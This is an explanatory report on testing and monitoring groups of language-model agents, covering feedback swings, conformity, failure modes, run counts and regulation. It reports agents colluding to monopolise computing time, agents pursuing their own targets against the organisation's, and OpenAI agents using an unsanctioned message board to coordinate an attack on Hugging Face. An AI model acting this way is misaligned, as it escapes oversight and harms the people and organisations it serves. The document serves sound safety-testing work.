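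Limits on the size or rate of actions keep swings within bounds but may not end them. If each of the seven agents can order or return at most 10 units per round, the gap no longer grows without end, but it settles into a permanent swing between a shortage of about 36 units and a surplus of about 34. A maximum price would have stopped the textbook's price from rising indefinitely without correcting either program. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget for its orders. Costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, but Llama's results still varied by 37% between runs.

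Damping lowers the gain by making each agent react less. If the seven agents each correct a tenth of the gap, the gain is 0.3 and the stock settles smoothly. The drawback is that an agent acting alone under this rule needs about seven rounds to halve the gap. The best fraction is 1/*N*, which closes the gap in one round, but an agent can use it only if it knows how many others are active.

Prompts can dampen swings among language-model agents. Bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told traders to chase trends and shrank when they told them to concentrate on the shares' fair value. Encouraging momentum trading raised the measured value by 5.32, and discouraging extrapolation lowered it by 2.23. The paper describes these figures as changes in how strongly a habit appeared in the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1, so the figures are presumably changes in price. The researchers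 propose that regulators could require prompts that dampen bubbles. This would depend on every firm complying, because an agent that chases trends can earn more when the others do not adapt, as the Gemini agent did.

Damping sometimes requires stronger reactions. The cruise-control systems would become more stable if they responded more strongly to the speed of the car ahead, or if they kept a longer following distance. Changing only some of the cars can also be enough. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment by Stern and colleagues in which one autonomous car smoothed out the stop-and-go waves of all the traffic on a circular track.

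Agents can also take turns, which spreads out corrections just as staggered access spreads out requests for an overloaded resource. If the seven agents act one after another and each sees the result of the previous correction, the gap shrinks to 0.7⁷, or about 8% of its original size. Acting together, they would have turned a shortage of 100 into a surplus of 110. Taking turns works only if the interval between agents is longer than the delay. If a shipment takes two weeks and the next agent orders after one week, it still reacts to a shortage that the previous agent has already ordered stock to reduce.

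## How a group of agents is tested and monitored

Six of the stock-keeping agents can manage one stock without trouble, but adding a seventh makes their corrections grow into ever larger swings. A tester who tried only six or fewer would miss this, so tests have to vary the group as well as its tasks.

### What to vary

Earlier experiments show how much each setting can matter:

| Setting | What changed with it |
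|---|---|
| Group size | Llama groups of up to five leaned towards one word, and groups of six or more settled on the other |
| Topology | Errors that began with a coordinator reached every agent, while most errors from workers did not |
| Model mix | Normally steady models joined in price bubbles when they traded with others |
| Order of action | Three of five models stopped deadlocking when agents took turns |
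| Message rounds | One message sent with each action barely helped Gemini agents, but three rounds beforehand ended their deadlocks |
| Length of run | Some price bubbles began only after 25 calm rounds |

Long runs can also change how individual agents behave. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a case in which Microsoft limited the length of conversations with an AI system, apparently because its behaviour got worse as conversations went on.

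The starting point also matters in testing, because a group can get stuck. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between two positions on gender. At each step, one agent saw the others' positions and chose again. Groups that began evenly split consistently moved to "gender self-identification". When 90% of the agents began on "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed there. The researchers call this misalignment, meaning that the group departs from its own usual choice. When they added 35 agents that never changed position, the group switched sides, and it did not switch back after they removed those agents. A good test therefore disturbs the group, ends the disturbance and checks whether the group recovers.

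On the project page of *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed and varying only how they interact, which makes it easier to attribute a failure to the interaction. In their medical case, however, they changed two agents' prompts to mention the senior doctor's status.

Testing every combination of settings quickly requires too many runs. Three group sizes, three topologies, three numbers of message rounds, and two options each for model mix, order and length give 216 combinations, or 4,320 runs at 20 runs each. Changing one setting at a time needs only ten conditions, but it misses failures that occur only when two settings are combined, such as a large group with few message rounds. Ten well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once. If one of them fails,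 the tester needs further runs to find out which settings caused the failure.

### Six failure modes and four stages

The most practical guide comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent. They describe six failure modes:

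- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes an unexpected mistake and others build on it.
- Communication failures: agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them.
- Deficient theory of mind: agents misjudge what others know, want or will do.
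- Mixed motives: agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the organisation's.

Monoculture and conformity can look alike, because both end with every agent giving the same wrong answer. A tester can tell them apart by first testing each agent alone on the same unfamiliar cases. If the agents already make the same errors, they share a blind spot, but if their errors match only after they have read one another's answers, conformity is the more likely cause. To test theory of mind, Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent write a one-sentence forecast of what the others will do, which the tester compares with what they did.

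The guide moves a system towards real use in four stages, so that early failures do little damage:

1. In simulation, the agents face simplified problems.
2. In a sandbox, they face realistic conditions but cannot affect anything outside.
3. In a pilot, they do real work on a small scale under close supervision.
4. In full deployment, the organisation monitors for known failures and gives people a way to report new ones.

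If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before going further. Pilots can mislead because supervisors may quietly fix problems that would stop the group later. One remedy is to count every such fix as a failure.

Reid and colleagues also propose multiplying the failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles real use. This does not work for a group that never failed in simulation, because the result is zero whatever the factor. It makes more sense to multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the test results.

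### Drawing the system first

A diagram can help testers decide what to test. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, proposes a notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams have separate symbols for predictable programs, agents whose behaviour involves chance, and people. Different lines show where these pass on information or a task, communicate in both directions, or coordinate by changing their surroundings. Process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows where a later step affects an earlier one. Upward arrows lead from several steps to a pattern they produce together.

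In a diagram of coding agents, the shared repository would be a link of the third kind, through which two agents can affect each other without exchanging a message. A dashed arrow would lead from failed tests back to new edits. Testers could then disturb that loop on purpose.

The diagrams are not enough to predict how the loop will behave. Darius and colleagues adopt a classification in which feedback tends to be stable if it mixes reinforcing and inhibiting influences, and unstable if it has only one kind. The stock-keeping agents are a counterexample. They only correct the gap, so their feedback is purely inhibiting, yet one agent settles smoothly and seven do not. The outcome depends on gain and delay, which the notation does not record. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that the notation has rules for drawing a system (a syntax) but none for working out its behaviour (a semantics).

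One study used a literature review and two imagined scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system, to identify 17 risks in seven categories. Testers can use the list to see what might go wrong, but not to judge how likely it is. The study leaves prevention to later work.

### A test plan for five coding agents

Suppose five agents share a code repository. Each takes tasks from a common list, claims the files it needs, edits them and runs tests on a server that can run two jobs at a time. Each agent merges its work after another agent has reviewed it.

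For every decision, the log should record the time, the model version and settings, and the exact text in the agent's prompt. Without that text, nobody can work out what influenced the choice. The log should also include every message, file claim, file release, test job, merge and reversal. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the agents' written reasoning as well, but warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its choice. The measures below therefore rely on actions.

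Agents that testers assume are isolated may not be. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reported this after OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. The log therefore has to cover network traffic and shared services as well as the intended channels.

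| Problem | Test situation | Measure | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The group chooses between two equally suitable software libraries | Share of runs that end on each library, compared with the agents' choices when alone | The 95% interval for either library extends above 70% |
| Stalling | Ordinary tasks, some of which need the same files | Share of runs in which no task finishes for 30 minutes although tasks remain | The 95% interval extends above 1% |
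| Swings | The tester breaks a test that all five agents depend on | Size of each swing in the number of waiting test jobs, divided by the size of the one before | The average ratio is 1 or more |

The group can reasonably settle on one library within a run, since consistent code is easier to maintain. The concern is that it might choose the same library in almost every run, because a flaw in that library would then reach almost every project that uses these agents.

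The stalling measure detects deadlocks, endless discussions and agents that keep undoing each other's work. The record of who was waiting for whom then shows which of these happened. In the third test, the agents may all rush to repair the broken test, get in one another's way and break more tests. The ratio estimates the magnitude of the feedback gain, but not its sign.

The limits in the last column are only examples. Developers should set their own before the first run, because they may be tempted to relax a limit after the system misses it. They should also give the same tasks to a single agent for comparison.

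After deployment, the same measures can run continuously. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends interrupting a run when the agents' views lose diversity, when one agent becomes dominant or when agents keep relying on a single source. It also proposes tracking how far an error travels and how widely it spreads. These signs will produce false alarms, because five agents that agree on a correct repair have also lost diversity. It is therefore better to pause the run while someone checks the repair than to shut it down automatically.

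Reading all the messages would take people too long, so another language model may have to look for misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues advise checking this model's verdicts against a sample that people have labelled, and repeating the check whenever the tasks, the topology or any of the models change.

### How many runs a claim needs

A few test runs without a failure prove very little. If a group deadlocks in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that 20 runs will show no deadlock. Even if it deadlocks in 5% of runs, the chance is 36%.

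The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a measured rate, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
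| 3,840 | 0.1% |

For the coding group, the 1% limit requires about 380 clean runs. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the group works. At 100 sessions a day, a 1% stall rate would mean about one stall a day.

One stall in the 380 runs would raise the upper end to about 1.5%, and a group with one stall would need about 560 runs to meet the limit. The team should decide in advance how many runs to do. If it keeps going until the result looks good enough, a group that is slightly too unreliable has many chances to pass by luck.

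Comparisons also need many runs. To show that a new rule has cut stalls from 20% to 10%, a team needs about 200 runs with the rule and 200 without it, by the usual statistical standards. Huang and colleagues report on their page that agents formed coalitions to monopolise cheap computing time in 4 of 6 trials. The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 90%, so the trials show that such coalitions happen but give little idea of how often.

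The sample size in a test of a group of agents is usually the number of runs, not the number of agents or answers. Twenty runs with five agents produce 100 final choices, but if the agents in each run always agree, those choices amount to only 20 independent observations. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with a new prompt or tool is effectively a different agent, so runs without problems on the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

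Deliberately creating a dangerous situation can reduce the number of runs needed to test for a rare failure. Suppose two agents claim files in conflicting order in 2% of logged sessions. The tester forces this situation 100 times, and the group deadlocks ten times. The estimated overall rate is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. With ordinary runs, it would take about 1,900 sessions without a deadlock to bring the upper bound down to 0.2%. This method works only for dangers the tester has thought of, and only if the 2% is accurate.

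### Estimating conformity and bias from logs

Logs can also show how strongly agents follow one another. For each answer after the first round, the tester notes how the visible answers were divided and what the agent chose next. Let *m* be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the following curve to nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions:

*P*(A) = ½ [tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

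This is Okawa's equation in another form. *β* corresponds to *J*/*T*, the strength of conformity relative to temperature, and *h* measures bias relative to the strength of conformity.

The curve becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the odds:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = 2*β*(*m* + *h*).

Suppose agents choose A 55% of the time when the visible answers are evenly split, and 90% of the time when 80% of them are A. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A is 0.20 at *m* = 0 and 2.20 at *m* = 0.6, so the line rises by about 3.33 per unit of *m*. Half of this slope gives *β* = 1.66, and dividing 0.20 by the slope gives *h* = 0.06. In practice, a tester would fit the line to many values of *m*.

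These two numbers indicate whether a large group can get stuck on the option its members disfavour. It can if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*.

In the example, *h*_c is about 0.18. A bias of 0.06 is too weak to move the group off B, so if enough agents start there, the group will stay there for a long time. De Marzo and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with 20 opinion pairs per model, in groups where about 95% of agents began on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

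Real debates are harder to analyse because the agents usually remember earlier steps and exchange reasons, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents did neither. An agent may also agree with the majority because it has the same evidence or bias, which would look like conformity in the fit. To avoid this, testers can show agents invented sets of answers with *m* chosen at random. This also provides data missing from the logs, since a group with a strong bias rarely produces a majority against that bias.

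A high *h* does not necessarily mean that a preference is unjustified, because in Okawa's model *h* also includes any pull towards the correct answer. Testers can isolate the bias by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the name of a library, and fitting the curve again.

### Fixing the rules or improving the agents

If a group fails its test, developers can change the rules for how the agents interact or try to improve each agent. Huang and colleagues favour changing the rules. They report that agents warned against collusion kept trying exploitative strategies as long as these were rewarded and nothing in the environment prevented them.

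An enforced rule is also much easier to test. If a program makes every agent claim files in numbered order, the agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, whichever models they run on. Testers only have to check that the program works and that agents can't bypass it. If the developers instead rely on agents that are good at avoiding deadlock, they need hundreds of test runs without a deadlock, and they have to repeat those runs after each model update.

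But a rule only prevents failures that somebody has foreseen and that a program can recognise. Agents that follow every rule for claiming files can still merge a faulty repair. Rules can also make a group rigid. According to the same project page, agents with fixed roles often followed them without asking for clarification, and groups did worse with moderately ambiguous instructions than with very clear or very vague ones. Better agents can help with problems that no rule covers. In the Beer Game, extra training halved the relative variation between runs for Qwen agents, with no change to the game's rules.

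The two approaches therefore suit different parts of the coding system. File claims, server quotas and message limits should be rules, because a program can enforce them. The agents, or the people who review their work, have to judge whether a repair is correct.

Developers already use some general limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that restricts how far agents can delegate tasks onwards and how many can run at once, and keeps the contexts of sub-agents separate. These measures limit how far a failure can spread, but they do not ensure that the remaining agents work well together.

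### What laws and standards ask for

Specific requirements for groups of agents are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, summarises the main laws as they stood in early 2026:

- The EU AI Act has transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A code of practice adds guidance for the most advanced ones on evaluation, risk assessment, security and reporting serious incidents.
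- California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.
- South Korea's framework act on AI has requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

None of the duties in this summary specifically covers interaction between agents. A general duty to assess risks or report incidents could still apply to a group, for instance if the law treats five connected agents as one system. The report also lists the risks that twelve companies cover in their voluntary safety frameworks. These include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not failures between agents.

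The report itself imposes no requirements. It discusses miscoordination, conflict, errors that spread and agents that fail together because they share a model, but says there is limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems. It also describes proposals to monitor how agents interact with tools and one another, although researchers are still studying ways to collect this information automatically. Such records could help establish who is liable for harm, which the report describes as particularly difficult when nobody can tell when or how a group failed.

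Voluntary guidance goes somewhat further. Reid and colleagues found no established standards for governing these systems in 2025, so they built on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the software security organisation OWASP has since included cascading failures between agents in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. It also argues that failures across several organisations' agents will need measures that no single party can put in place alone. For example, a company can log its own coding agents, but if they work with a supplier's agents, it also needs the supplier's records to trace an error to its source.
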